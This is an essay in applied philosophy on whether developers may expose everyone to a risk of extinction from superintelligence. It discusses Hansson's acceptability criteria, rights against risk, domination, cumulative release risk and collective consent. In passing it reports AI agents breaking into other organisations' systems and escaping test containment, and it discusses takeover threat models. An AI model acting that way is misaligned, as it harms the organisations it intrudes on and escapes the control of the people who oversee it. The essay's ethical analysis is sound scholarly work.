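Suppose, on a scale from 0 to 10, that having no fire protection scores 8 if there is a fire and 0 if there isn't. The alarm scores 2 and 1, and the sprinklers 0 and 5. The owner should install the alarm because its worst score is 2, compared with 5 for the sprinklers and 8 for no protection. Hansson admits that the formula is somewhat too exact. It differs from assuming that the worst will happen, because each score already takes into account how likely a fire seemed beforehand.

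Hansson argues that imagining a future accident makes people take it more seriously, even if their knowledge and values stay the same. After a real accident, companies seldom say that it was an acceptable part of maximising total benefit. They say that they should have done more, or that someone else was to blame. Hansson advises risk managers to make a decision they could defend even if an accident happened. This is plausible, but he offers no experimental evidence that the method improves decisions, and he leaves open whether it would help people to agree.

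The developers of a superintelligence would have to look back on their decision from a future in which the system had killed everyone. Hansson says in a footnote that if the decision-maker is no longer there to reason, we can imagine an evaluator with the same moral standards. The developers could tell this evaluator that the chance had seemed tiny, unless they had shared Amodei's 2023 estimate of 10 to 25%. They would also have to look back from a future in which they had waited and people had died of diseases a superintelligence could have cured. Which decision is harder to defend depends on how likely each future looked at the time, and on whether waiting would have lost the benefits or only delayed them.

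Hansson thinks that uncertainty tends to widen the range of permissible choices. For example, a man who has little idea which of two plays his wife would prefer may buy tickets for the one he would like himself. The same reasoning isn't a very convincing defence for a developer who goes ahead when nobody has reliable odds of an AI catastrophe. A wrong guess about the play does far less harm than a catastrophe would, and uncertainty about AI also weakens the case that its benefits justify the danger. Hansson says elsewhere that it would be irrational to ignore every sign of danger short of full scientific proof.

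### Who is exposed, who gains and who decides

Hansson and the philosopher Hélène Hermansson developed seven questions about the relations among three parties: the people exposed to a risk, the people who benefit and the people who decide. They illustrated the questions with examples from the railways. One person can have all three roles, as when a climber takes a risk for her own pleasure. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson 2018) later turned this three-party model into a procedure. An analyst first identifies who has which role, then looks for ethically troubling combinations of roles, and finally considers matters such as how the risks and benefits are distributed. Hansson meant the procedure to supplement ordinary risk analysis.

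Hansson doesn't appear to have applied his theory to superintelligence. His *List of Publications in English* (2016) includes papers in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, but they are about how to update databases and sets of beliefs. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) adapts his method to AI, using the example of an autonomous library system, but it is about how a machine should make ethical choices, not whether anyone should build such a machine.

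Hermansson and Hansson first ask how much the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, which is also part of the 2013 criterion. If there is a 1% chance that superintelligence will soon kill a 40-year-old who would otherwise live another 40 years, she loses 0.4 years of life on average, and a modest medical advance would make up for that. At 25% she loses ten years, and only a far larger advance would make up for it. People who disagree about the odds will therefore disagree about whether she gains. Häggström, in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, considers the present course of AI the greatest single risk factor for the rest of the 2020s, while others think the danger is remote. Whether she gains also depends on what other AI could do. If safer, more specialised AI could produce the same medicines, superintelligence would expose her to extra danger for little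 extra benefit.

How fairly the risks and benefits are distributed depends partly on the kind of catastrophe. Extinction would kill everyone, but a disaster that killed millions might harm poor countries most. That would be less fair by Hansson's standards, because he wants a justice-seeking practice to limit the risks borne by people who are already disadvantaged.

The next step in Hansson's model is to consider whether redistribution or compensation could make the arrangement less unfair. Nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction, so any payment would have to come beforehand, or out of the profits if no extinction occurred. A company that had bound itself to share its profits worldwide would have a better claim to be seeking justice than one that only predicted cheaper goods.

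The people exposed have very little part in the decision. If AI caused human extinction, a farmer in Chad would die along with Sam Altman, but the farmer has no say in what OpenAI does and no vote in the country that regulates it. AI development most clearly fails the 2013 criterion here, since Altman is also exposed and has far more influence than the others. Hansson asks only that each person have as much influence as everyone could have without losing the benefits, so he doesn't require that everyone be able to run a company. It is hard to believe that a public vote or an international agreement would destroy those benefits, though someone who thinks that any delay would hand the lead to a reckless rival would dispute this.

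Hermansson and Hansson also ask whether the people exposed have all the relevant information. Companies publish some of it, as Anthropic did after its models broke into other organisations' systems, but they don't have reliable odds to publish.

This makes it hard to infer from people's use of AI that they accept the risk. Rogers and colleagues reject a similar inference about breast cancer screening. Many women attend, but if they know little about overdiagnosis (a diagnosis that does more harm than good), they are not knowingly accepting that risk. In addition, chatbot users are benefiting from today's models. They can't yet have benefited from a superintelligence, but its developers would expose them to the danger as soon as they ran it.

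The model also covers exposed people who can't take part in the decision at all, most clearly young children. Others can only ask what these people would have reason to accept, and a developer with money at stake is not the best person to answer for them.

The last question is whether the decision-makers benefit from other people's exposure. The owners and heads of AI companies do if things go well, which gives them a motive to underestimate the danger. They might reply that they are taking the same risk themselves. Hansson considers a related test from negligence law, which asks whether an average person would take a precaution if he bore all its costs and got all its benefits. He thinks the test is useful as a warning but too lax as a standard. Even if most people would take a risk, that doesn't entitle them to impose it on someone more cautious.

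### Is "equitable" too vague?

Hansson gives no formula for deciding whether it would be equitable for superintelligence to make an AI company's shareholders a thousand times richer and the farmer in Chad twice as rich. He called his 2004 rule preliminary and said it needed to be made more specific. Steigleder complained in *Risk and Rights* (2012) that philosophers working on acceptable risk had produced only sketches.

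The 2013 criterion is more detailed, but Rogers and colleagues could not find it fully applied to any real practice. They tried it on three kinds of preventive medicine: an idealised public breast cancer screening programme, commercial genome tests, and a guideline that lowered the threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure. None met all the conditions. The screening programme did best because it offered all women equal access, but experts had designed it without the women's involvement, and it wasn't clear that taking part was to an individual woman's advantage.

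Rogers and colleagues' conclusion depended largely on how broadly they defined the practice. Healthcare as a whole probably benefits everyone who has access to it, while a particular screening programme may not. Similarly, a defender of superintelligence could treat it as part of modern technology, which has benefited nearly everyone, while a critic could treat the race to build it as a separate practice. Hansson recommends considering one sector at a time, which favours the critic. Rogers and colleagues also note that healthcare doesn't seem to depend on any particular service, and the economy likewise doesn't seem to depend on superintelligence.

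The condition about influence is also awkward, because a society could formally meet it by giving nobody any influence. Rogers and colleagues observe that citizens have few formal ways to affect traffic rules, even though driving is Hansson's own example of an acceptable practice. Hansson also says little about whether a practice must meet every condition in full.

Hansson could reply that a vague rule can still settle clear cases. We don't need an exact theory of fair shares to see that it is unfair for one class to do all the dangerous work, or that the farmer has less influence than he could have. Hansson asks only that a practice seek justice, partly because it is unclear what perfect justice would involve. The risk analysts' rule is more precise, but only because they ignore how risks and benefits are distributed. For AI, they would still have to guess the odds.

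These replies are reasonable, but they don't deal with the screening programme. If a free and carefully run health service fails the test, failing it can't be enough to show that a practice is seriously wrong. Hansson would do better to treat the conditions as matters of degree. Screening would still meet them much better than superintelligence, because a woman can decline a mammogram.

### A technology without a system

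The first motorists endangered pedestrians who had no car and were unlikely to get one. If Hansson requires a fair exchange of risks to exist before anyone is exposed to risk, he seems to forbid every dangerous invention, including those that later benefit everyone.

Hansson's account can permit motorists to expose pedestrians to risk because it allows people to exchange different kinds of risk. The pedestrians already exposed others to risk with their smoky chimneys and unpredictable horses, so the motorists were joining an existing system. But the exchange justifies a new risk only if that risk is roughly comparable to the old ones. Catastrophic AI risk doesn't meet that condition, since nothing a farmer does exposes Sam Altman to anything like a chance of extinction.

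Hansson could also say that a justice-seeking practice can develop along with the technology. In his encyclopedia entry, he describes how engineers tested air bags on dummies of many sizes before car makers introduced them on a large scale around 1990. The bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers studied the accidents and made the bags much safer. The people exposed early on had some reason to put up with the danger, because someone was looking for problems and fixing them. Developers can find and fix problems in their current AI models this way, but they can't do so with a superintelligence whose first serious failure kills everyone.

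A third possibility is to accept that nobody may build superintelligence until a suitable system exists. This isn't absurd, because governments could create much of that system in advance, including a public vote, an independent body with the power to stop a project, and a binding agreement to share the profits. But if governments never agreed, the rule would forbid even a superintelligence that had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and would greatly benefit everyone.

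Hypothetical retrospection is more flexible, because it requires only that we choose the least unacceptable option when none is fully acceptable. Giving up such large benefits might be harder to defend than going ahead without worldwide agreement. Hansson presents his rule as emerging from hypothetical retrospection, so he could allow an exception here. Developers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would find it much harder to claim the same exception, because they would have to defend having taken that chance with the lives of people who had no say.

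## Is there a right not to be put at risk?

Hansson starts from the right not to be put at risk. Other philosophers have doubted that anyone has such a right, because it is hard to say what a person has lost when a risk causes no harm. Suppose someone puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the man never finds out. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called this a pure risk, because no harm follows.

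Smith (2024) points out in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that we treat the shooter much as we treat people who violate rights. No amount of fun could justify what he did, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him. Yet the sleeper is no worse off than if the shooter had stayed at home.

The question matters for AI because extinction leaves no survivors. If a company takes a 1% risk of extinction, people will be alive afterwards to complain only if extinction didn't happen, in which case the company's gamble harmed nobody. So if only actual harm can wrong people, no survivor could correctly say that the company wronged them by taking the risk.

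### Is a risk already a harm?

The sleeper's complaint would be easy to explain if the risk itself harmed him. The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein thinks risks do harm people. Steigleder adapts one of her examples, in which an airline lets a full plane take off with a defect that could stop an engine. He agrees with her that the passengers' higher chance of dying already harms them.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argued that we talk about risks only because we don't know enough. Suppose a toxin in a factory makes 25% of the workers ill. If it affects only people with a certain trait, those workers were bound to fall ill and the others were never in danger. On this view, the 25% describes the group and what we know about it, not something that has happened to each worker. Perry later accepted that some exposures do leave a person more prone to disease, but his original point applies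 well to AI. If training has already made a model harmless, it is strange to say that running it harmed eight billion people.

Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, considers two ways that risk might be harmful. Being at risk might itself make a person's life worse, for example by frustrating a preference for safety, or it might do harm through consequences such as distress. Maheshwari finds only the second view plausible. That view would cover people who are distressed by the risk from AI, but not people who don't worry about the danger or have never heard of it. It would also imply that a company could reduce the harm by keeping the risk secret.

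A person can wrong someone without harming them. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian without him noticing. Rowe observes that the driver wrongs the pedestrian on several plausible accounts, and treats whether the risk also harms him as a separate question.

John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, thinks that imposing a risk on someone wrongs them by reducing their autonomy. He compares it to laying traps around a person, which leaves them fewer safe paths even if they don't know about the traps and never step in one. Steigleder objects that the toxin closes no path to a worker who lacks the trait. He adds that holes in a pavement also limit where we can walk, but we don't mind them much if the builders have fenced them off. An AI catastrophe would leave people no safe path, but the reason to object is that they might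 die, and their loss of options seems secondary.

Steigleder's own, simpler argument is that if other people have a duty not to kill me, they can't be free to create a danger of killing me without a good reason. What counts as a danger depends on what a reasonable person would believe at the time, so the shooter wrongs the sleeper even though the chamber was empty.

### The problem of paralysis

Smith asks us to imagine a man whose toaster has perhaps a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. If the neighbour has a right against every such risk, and nobody may ever infringe a right, the man may not make toast. In a block of flats, any resident could veto any other resident's use of a toaster.

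*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm 2016) examines two ways to defend the right against the problem of paralysis. The right might cover only risks above some threshold, or a good enough reason might override it. Holm finds serious practical problems with both defenses, and thinks paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

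Although Nozick came close to treating rights as absolute, he suggested that driving and mining might differ from Russian roulette played with tiny odds because they have value for society and are a normal part of people's lives. Smith is unconvinced, arguing that making toast would be no less acceptable if few people owned toasters, and that roulette would be little better if a town made it a tradition. Nozick's suggestion would also make building superintelligence more acceptable as more companies did it, but the number of companies doing it seems a poor reason to accept it.

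Thomson rejected a general right not to be put at risk. She thought driving past someone was too insignificant to infringe anybody's rights. She considered limiting the right to high risks, but rejected that too. She could still condemn imposing a 1% chance of extinction, since an act can be wrong without infringing a right, but she would need some other explanation of why it was wrong.

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, instead holds that we have a right against every risk but, like Hansson, denies that it is absolute. He borrows an argument from Thomson. A man who will die without a certain drug may take some from an absent neighbour's supply. The drug is hers, so he infringes her right and owes her compensation, but he does nothing wrong. The greater the burden on her, the more good his act would have to do. If she needed the drug to survive, it would be wrong for him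 to take it.

McCarthy applies this to risks by measuring the burden on each person as expected harm, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm counts the same as a certain one-unit harm. Making toast burdens the neighbour so little that a small pleasure justifies it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a critically injured person to hospital. Ordinarily, no amount of good justifies exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

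Smith objects that if a wish for toast can justify infringing a neighbour's rights, those rights don't seem to be worth much. McCarthy answers that the idea of a trivial infringement sounds wrong only to people who still half-believe that rights are absolute. He also suspects that we don't take small risks to very large numbers of people seriously enough.

McCarthy has more trouble with a man who plays Russian roulette on his neighbour using a gun with a million chambers. A Sunday drive might carry the same one-in-a-million risk and give the same pleasure, but most of us would allow only the drive. McCarthy's explanation is that the shooter intends to impose the risk, while the driver merely foresees it. Smith replies with a man who plays the same roulette because a stranger has promised him toast. This man has no wish to endanger anyone, yet he is hardly any better than the first man. Smith's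 example therefore counts against AI developers who want credit for meaning well.

Imposing a 1% chance of extinction would infringe the rights of eight billion people. McCarthy is inclined to think these infringements add up to a stronger objection, though he admits that philosophers have no settled theory of how rights combine. He doesn't say how much benefit would be enough to outweigh the objection, so a developer could still argue that the medicines or wealth AI could produce would justify the risk. McCarthy also says that people should normally seek consent even when they could justify going ahead without it, unless asking would be too onerous. Asking gets harder as the number of people at risk grows, so developers could use this exception most easily when they endanger the most people.

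### Thresholds

A threshold seems to deal with both our cases. If the right covers only risks above one in 500,000, a figure Smith uses for illustration, the risk from the toast is well below it and a 1% chance of extinction is 5,000 times above it.

But the shooter can also get below the threshold by choosing at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which is loaded, with a single bullet. The chance of death is then one in 600,000, yet surely a bystander may still knock the gun out of his hand.

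Thresholds also encourage people to spread a danger over more people. McCarthy and Smith both discuss a man who wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. In Smith's version, dumping it in a pond would give one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, while pouring it into a river would give each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. Under the threshold, he should use the river, although the chance that he harms somebody would rise from 0.1% to about 63% if the individual risks are independent.

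A threshold for individual risk also fails to distinguish a risk of extinction from a risk to far fewer people. Häggström's hypothetical AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Each person faces the same small risk as each person by the river, so the threshold permits both. But the expected number of deaths is 8,000 for the model and at most one for the river. A lower threshold for more severe harms doesn't help if severity means only what happens to each victim, because each victim loses one life in either case. We would have to count how many people could die together, which is hard to derive from any one person's right.

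For Steigleder, the number does matter. He holds that some risks are generally permitted because banning them would restrict people's freedom too much. These include risks of mild harm, risks of damage that the agent can almost fully compensate for, and risks of death that the agent can control by taking care. His examples of controllable risks are using a gas stove and, more controversially, driving carefully. Making toast also belongs in this group, since someone who maintains his toaster and stays in the kitchen can be confident that he won't burn the building down.

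All other risks are forbidden without a special justification. They include risks that look controllable but would affect a great many people if control failed, so an AI developer can't get permission just by promising to be careful. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 also suggest that the developers' control was not good enough.

Steigleder allows three justifications for putting people at risk. The people exposed may have explicitly agreed. There may be an emergency in which more fundamental rights are at stake, though this doesn't justify a permanent practice. Or the risk may belong to a practice that better protects everyone's rights by preventing greater dangers that nothing safer could prevent. Without worldwide agreement, developers would most likely have to rely on the third. If humanity faced a 5% chance of extinction from a disease that only a superintelligence could stop, a 1%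 risk from the superintelligence might be justified. Expecting large benefits would not be enough. This standard is demanding, but it still permits everyday risks such as making toast.

### Would a catastrophe need explaining?

Smith thinks the puzzles arise because philosophers measure risk only by probability. He calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it needs an explanation beyond the act itself. If the sleeper is shot, no further explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be in one of the chambers and the one behind the barrel was as normal a place as any. If the neighbour dies because someone made toast, something else must have happened too, such as faulty wiring, a gas leak or the cook falling asleep. Smith proposes that we have a right against acts from which harm to us would not be abnormal enough.

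To make this more exact, Smith ranks possible situations by how normal they are, with the most normal at zero. A harm's abnormality is the difference in rank between the most normal situations in which someone performs the act and the most normal ones in which the act also causes the harm. It is zero for roulette, however many revolvers there are, and high for toast. Smith tentatively suggests that abnormality matters because someone isn't fully responsible for a harm that needed a further, independent cause.

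We can't get the answer for AI from the 1% figure. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marks the anniversary of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill us all. If that is right, extinction is the normal result and survival would need explaining. We could reach the same verdict on the milder view that developers can't tell which goals their training will produce. Dangerous goals may then be no more surprising than any particular set of winning lottery numbers.

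In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson took a different view. He accepted that a superintelligence could have monstrous goals, but called this "a nontrivial achievement", because separating great intelligence from decent aims normally takes effort. A catastrophe would then be more like a toaster fire. If it were abnormal enough, a developer could run a 1% chance of extinction without infringing Smith's proposed right, which is hard to believe. Smith mentions that we could also accept a right against probable harms. On this combined view, a 1% chance of extinction would be an infringement whether or not the catastrophe was abnormal.

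Events have made the comparison with a toaster harder to defend. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptics used to say they would panic once AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and writes that "the wild prophecies have come true". Someone who argues that AI could kill everyone now has less to explain about how an agent might escape a test environment than in 2023, but must still explain how that escape could lead to everyone's death.

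Smith acknowledges that the verdict also depends on how we describe the act. Extinction sounds abnormal if a company "releases a product", but much less so if it "runs a system cleverer than its makers, with goals they can't check". And if AI training is like roulette, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction would infringe everyone's rights. An important enough benefit might still justify imposing the risk, since Smith doesn't claim that rights are absolute.

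### Unchecked power

In 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother said that the company "didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that such tests can wrong people even when nobody gets hurt, because they put the residents' safety at the company's mercy.

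Maheshwari and Nyholm call this domination, a term from the republican tradition in political philosophy. In that tradition, a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could turn cruel at any time, even if he probably won't. Maheshwari and Nyholm look for three features: the person imposing the risk has power over those exposed, they can't easily escape it, and the power is arbitrary, meaning it can be used at will and with impunity. In Arizona, companies had moved their tests from states with stricter rules, and no law required them to consult the residents.

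A frisbee player in a park also endangers other people as he pleases. Maheshwari and Nyholm concede that this may be a reason against playing, but think the benefits often outweigh it. They could say the same about making toast, which puts a neighbour at risk of fire. A better answer might be that fire regulations and courts limit what a man can do with his toaster, so his power over his neighbour is not really unchecked.

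The people who run AI companies have power over the farmer in Chad, and he can't escape it. Their power is not entirely arbitrary, because governments can regulate them. But no one could punish them after an extinction, so any effective check has to come beforehand.

This complaint still applies if the chance of extinction falls from 1% to one in a million, because the same few people still decide. That helps explain why someone might resent even a small risk, but it also means we can't use domination to judge how much danger is too much. A government that accepted a 10% chance of extinction after a fair vote, with oversight from independent courts, might dominate nobody and still do something terrible. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add the absence of domination to Hansson's conditions for an acceptable risk, and they don't claim that domination is the only thing wrong with imposing risks.

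### Why a limit for each release is not enough

The risks from harmless-looking acts add up. Suppose each round of toast has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a particular resident, and a hundred other households in her building each make one round a day. Her total risk is about one in 27,000 a year, some 18 times the threshold that permitted each round. She may still have no complaint, because she makes toast too and the total is small, but we can't tell that by examining each round separately.

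The same problem arises for the limit on AI risk that Scott Aaronson proposed for himself. In *Should GPT exist?*, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed in February 2023 that his own "might be as high as 0.02". When readers confused this tolerance with a forecast, he also estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, again at about 2%. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

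Aaronson was putting a price on the whole bargain, and a simple sum supports Häggström's warning against treating the 2% as an allowance for each new model. If every release has an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity survives each one with probability 0.98, and survives *n* of them with probability

0.98ⁿ.

This is about 82% after 10 releases, 50.3% after 34, and 49.3% after 35. Since every company's releases count, it might not take many years to reach 35.

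It could be too pessimistic to assume that the risks from successive releases are independent, so that surviving one is no evidence about the next. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the usual training method produces hostile models, that any hostile model would kill everyone at once, and that the method is otherwise safe. Then surviving the first release shows that the method is safe, and the total risk stays at 2% no matter how many models follow. But newer models are more capable, so surviving one may be little evidence that its successor is safe. If the risk starts at 2% and grows by a tenth with each release, the chance of survival falls below one half after 16 releases.

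However, Häggström's objection to the rule doesn't depend on the independence assumption. The rule lets a developer take a 2% risk as judged at the time of release, when we already know that the earlier models didn't kill us. If each release is accurately estimated to carry the full 2% risk, the chance of surviving all 35 is still 0.98³⁵, whatever caused the risks.

To keep the total at 2% over 35 equally risky releases, developers would have to hold each one to about 0.058%, or one in 1,700. If releases continued indefinitely, even that would eventually exceed the limit. The risk from each release would have to keep shrinking, for example from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, while the models became more powerful. No company could ensure this alone, because its rivals' releases count toward the same limit. Steigleder describes a similar problem with exhaust fumes. One car does no noticeable damage to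 anyone's health, but many cars do, and only rules that cover all drivers can keep the total down.

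## Can anyone consent to a risk that falls on everyone?

People can give up a right against risk, as patients do when they agree to an operation. A surgeon who operates on a patient without her permission wrongs her even if the operation goes well, but he does nothing wrong if she has agreed to it. If everyone on Earth gave AI developers the same kind of permission, nobody could complain that the developers had risked their life against their will.

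Before a patient can give informed consent, her doctor has to tell her what he plans to do, what might go wrong and what else she could choose. She has to understand what he says, and nobody may threaten or deceive her into agreeing. She must also be free to refuse. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, may refuse a blood transfusion even if her doctors think she will die without it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, Plato argued against democracy by saying that people who need governing should go to someone able to govern, just as a sick man goes to a physician. Modern medical ethics rejects even the medical half of this argument, since one patient with no training can overrule any number of experts. An older version of the entry traces the consent rule in research partly to the Nuremberg Code, which responded to Nazi experiments on human beings by making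 the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential".

Medicine can follow this rule because one patient's refusal doesn't stop the next patient from having the operation. But one person can't refuse the danger from a superintelligence while her neighbour accepts it. Even some medical research can't follow the rule. Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019) note in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* that researchers who study whole populations can't get fully informed, specific consent from the participants.

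### The veto problem

By 2006 several writers had tried to extend informed consent to engineering, land use and business, and Hansson argued that they had failed. A single objector can stop a railway or a power station if everyone affected has the right to refuse. Without that right, some people will have to live with a risk they never accepted, and Hansson thinks we shouldn't call that informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted in Häggström).

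Giving everyone a veto is a serious obstacle even for small projects. Suppose a factory needs the agreement of all 1,000 residents of a town, and each independently has a 99% chance of agreeing. The chance that they all agree is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If only one person in a million objected to a superintelligence, 8,000 people would each be able to stop it.

Hansson also objected that a company often can't say exactly whom its project will affect. This is less of a problem for extinction, which would affect everyone alive. His other objection, which applies more strongly to AI, is that people who give or refuse consent are responding to a finished proposal, when they might have preferred to help design a different one. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to close the "gates" to autonomous, general-purpose AI that is smarter than humans, and to build powerful AI tools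 instead. A referendum between superintelligence and no further AI would give his supporters no way to vote for what they want.

The philosopher Jukka Varelius defended collective informed consent against the veto problem. He thinks a veto is sometimes appropriate, and that otherwise each person's say should depend on how much she has at stake. Someone whose health a factory threatens would have more say than someone who would merely dislike looking at it. Someone who owned land that meant nothing to him could not refuse its use to people who needed it to survive. Asveld (2006) reaches a similar compromise in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, arguing that technology calls for a more extensive consent procedure than medicine does, but one that gives the individual less decisive authority.

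Varelius's rule works best when some people have much more at stake than others. In an AI catastrophe almost everyone could lose their life, so almost everyone would get a large say, and the rule wouldn't settle their disagreements. If we measured the stakes in years of life, a girl of five would have perhaps eight times as much to lose as a man of eighty, but she is too young to use her larger say. A large say is also weaker than consent, because a person who has one can still be overruled, whereas only the patient has a say in whether a surgeon operates on her.

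Häggström thinks the closest comparison to superintelligence in the literature on consent may be geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. No one could opt out of the effects, and some regions might suffer while others gained. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), observes that people want consent to serve two purposes here. It might give a government or international body the authority to decide, and it might justify the resulting risk to each individual who bears it. A body could have the authority to decide and still owe a justification to someone its decision endangered.

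Wong doubts that explicit consent, as used in medicine, could serve either purpose for geoengineering. Nobody could ask everyone, including people who don't yet exist. It is also unclear how agreement could be voluntary when refusing changes nothing. But he thinks these problems don't show that geoengineering must be illegitimate, because political philosophers recognise other kinds of consent.

### Does using a chatbot count?

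Using a chatbot could count as consent to the AI industry's risks only for the people who use one. A defender of AI companies might argue that these users have given tacit or implied consent, as a diner who orders a meal agrees to pay for it without saying so. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Even if all of them had agreed to the risks, about seven billion other people would not have, apart from those who use a rival product.

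It is doubtful that the billion users have agreed either. The diner knows that ordering commits him to paying, and he can avoid the bill by leaving before he orders. But a woman who believes AI may kill her can't avoid the danger by closing her account. She faces practically the same risk whether or not she uses a chatbot, so she has no selfish reason to give up its help with her tax return. Her use of it therefore doesn't show whether she accepts the risk.

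Clicking "I agree" does little to establish consent to a risk that falls on everyone. Websites already get permission to collect personal data this way, and critics doubt that the permission means anything. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that companies can't feasibly collect individual consent for every use of data, and suggest that assemblies could consent collectively instead. A chatbot's terms of service would be even less suited to getting consent to a risk of extinction, because one user would be agreeing to a danger to everyone else.

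Wong discusses another version of implied consent, in which we infer what risks people accept from their choices in similar situations, as Starr did with accident statistics. To do this, we would have to assume that one scale can measure very different risks, that the values people show in the market also hold outside it, and that those values don't change over time. Wong also worries that the method gives experts too much power, since anyone who claims to know the right scale can announce what the public has agreed to.

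The comparison is especially weak for extinction. A motorcyclist who knowingly accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying on the road this year would not necessarily accept the same chance of extinction, even if he valued AI as much as his motorcycle. Extinction would also kill his children, who would probably outlive him if he died in a crash.

### What would people agree to?

Doctors operate on an unconscious patient because she would surely agree if she could. Relying on this hypothetical consent is sensible when nobody can ask the patient and waiting would kill her. It is harder to justify for superintelligence. Someone might argue that any rational person would accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for the benefits, but most adults could be asked whether they do.

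Wong raises a more basic difficulty. If people have not agreed to something, it is unclear why their imaginary agreement should bind them. If any reasonable person would agree because the arrangement is fair, then its fairness justifies it, and we don't need to mention consent. People also disagree about what makes a life good, and geoengineering might change human living conditions enough for this disagreement to matter. Superintelligence might change them far more. It is hard to find a bargain that would satisfy both someone who longs to live for a thousand years and someone who thinks such a life would no longer be a human one.

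In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström imagines asking the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that most people would think the question crazy rather than answer 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, and people might answer differently if they had time to think. A defender of superintelligence could say that such people are confused about what they want. As Häggström points out, that would be paternalism, which sets aside what people consent to.

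Hypothetical consent is more useful for young children, who can't give any other kind. Parents normally decide for them, and a father may consent to his daughter's operation because it affects her and he knows her well. But parents who disagreed about superintelligence would be deciding for one another's children too.

It is harder to apply a requirement of consent to future people. If AI caused human extinction, they would never exist, so none of them would be people whose permission the developers had failed to get, even though the loss might be enormous. But if humanity survived under the permanent control of an AI, generations would live with a decision they had no part in and could not reverse. They would have much the same complaint as people born into a climate their ancestors had engineered.

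Wong thinks that people's preferred model of consent depends partly on their view of democracy. Those who think a decision is legitimate only if everyone subject to it has taken part in discussing it tend to demand explicit consent. People who are content to let elected representatives decide may require only hypothetical consent to the institutions. The geoengineering researchers Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer moved towards this second view between 2009, when they wanted informed consent for geoengineering research, and 2013, when they argued that political legitimacy should replace it. They would allow a decision if it was made by legitimate institutions that represented everyone affected and respected their moral rights.

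That is a form of collective authorisation, meaning approval by a legitimate group decision that binds people who disagree. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) would give objectors even less power, arguing in *Earned Consent* that the need for states and their citizens to consent to solar geoengineering can be overridden.

### Can anyone be informed about the risk?

A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 2% death rate, because many people have already had it. Superintelligence has no such track record, so people asked to accept the risk could honestly be told only that informed people's estimates of the danger range from a few per cent to near certainty.

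Wong sees scientific ignorance as an obstacle to valid consent, because nobody can give people knowledge that doesn't exist. This seems too strict. Neither the first volunteers to take a new drug nor their doctors know how dangerous it is, but the volunteers can understand that nobody knows and agree anyway. So a voter could be adequately informed about AI without reliable odds, provided she heard about the disagreement and had some idea of the reasons behind it.

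Those reasons are hard to explain, because experts disagree about what the danger is and how large it is. Nielsen (2025) thinks the fundamental problem is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever used it, including the power to create dangerous new technologies more easily. In his view, many people dismiss the whole risk because they find rogue AI implausible. If he is right, a voter who had heard only about rogue AI might approve of superintelligence without considering the greater danger.

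It also matters who writes the leaflet. The developers know most about their own systems, but they have money at stake in the outcome. People with opposing views could write it together, as happens in some referendums, though voters would still have to decide whom to trust.

The information would also go out of date with each new model. One solution is what bioethicists call broad consent, in which a person agrees once to a set of rules and a body that applies them, rather than to each study. Voters might approve an international regulator with the power to stop a dangerous release. Wong notes that philosophers disagree about whether broad consent is genuine consent. Broad consent would at least suit AI better than a single vote on superintelligence, since the regulator could use evidence that didn't exist when people voted.

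### The demand for a democratic decision

Häggström accepts that the medical notion of informed consent doesn't suit large engineering projects. He still thinks AI companies should not go ahead without "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. He would want this even if nobody died, because he expects a successful superintelligence to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. Imposing such a change without a clear democratic mandate seems to him an injustice in itself.

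This was Häggström's position in 2025. He asked for more in 2026, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an argument for building superintelligence fairly soon. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Häggström complained that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He conceded that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete ban, which even he thought "a bit much", but said it was reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

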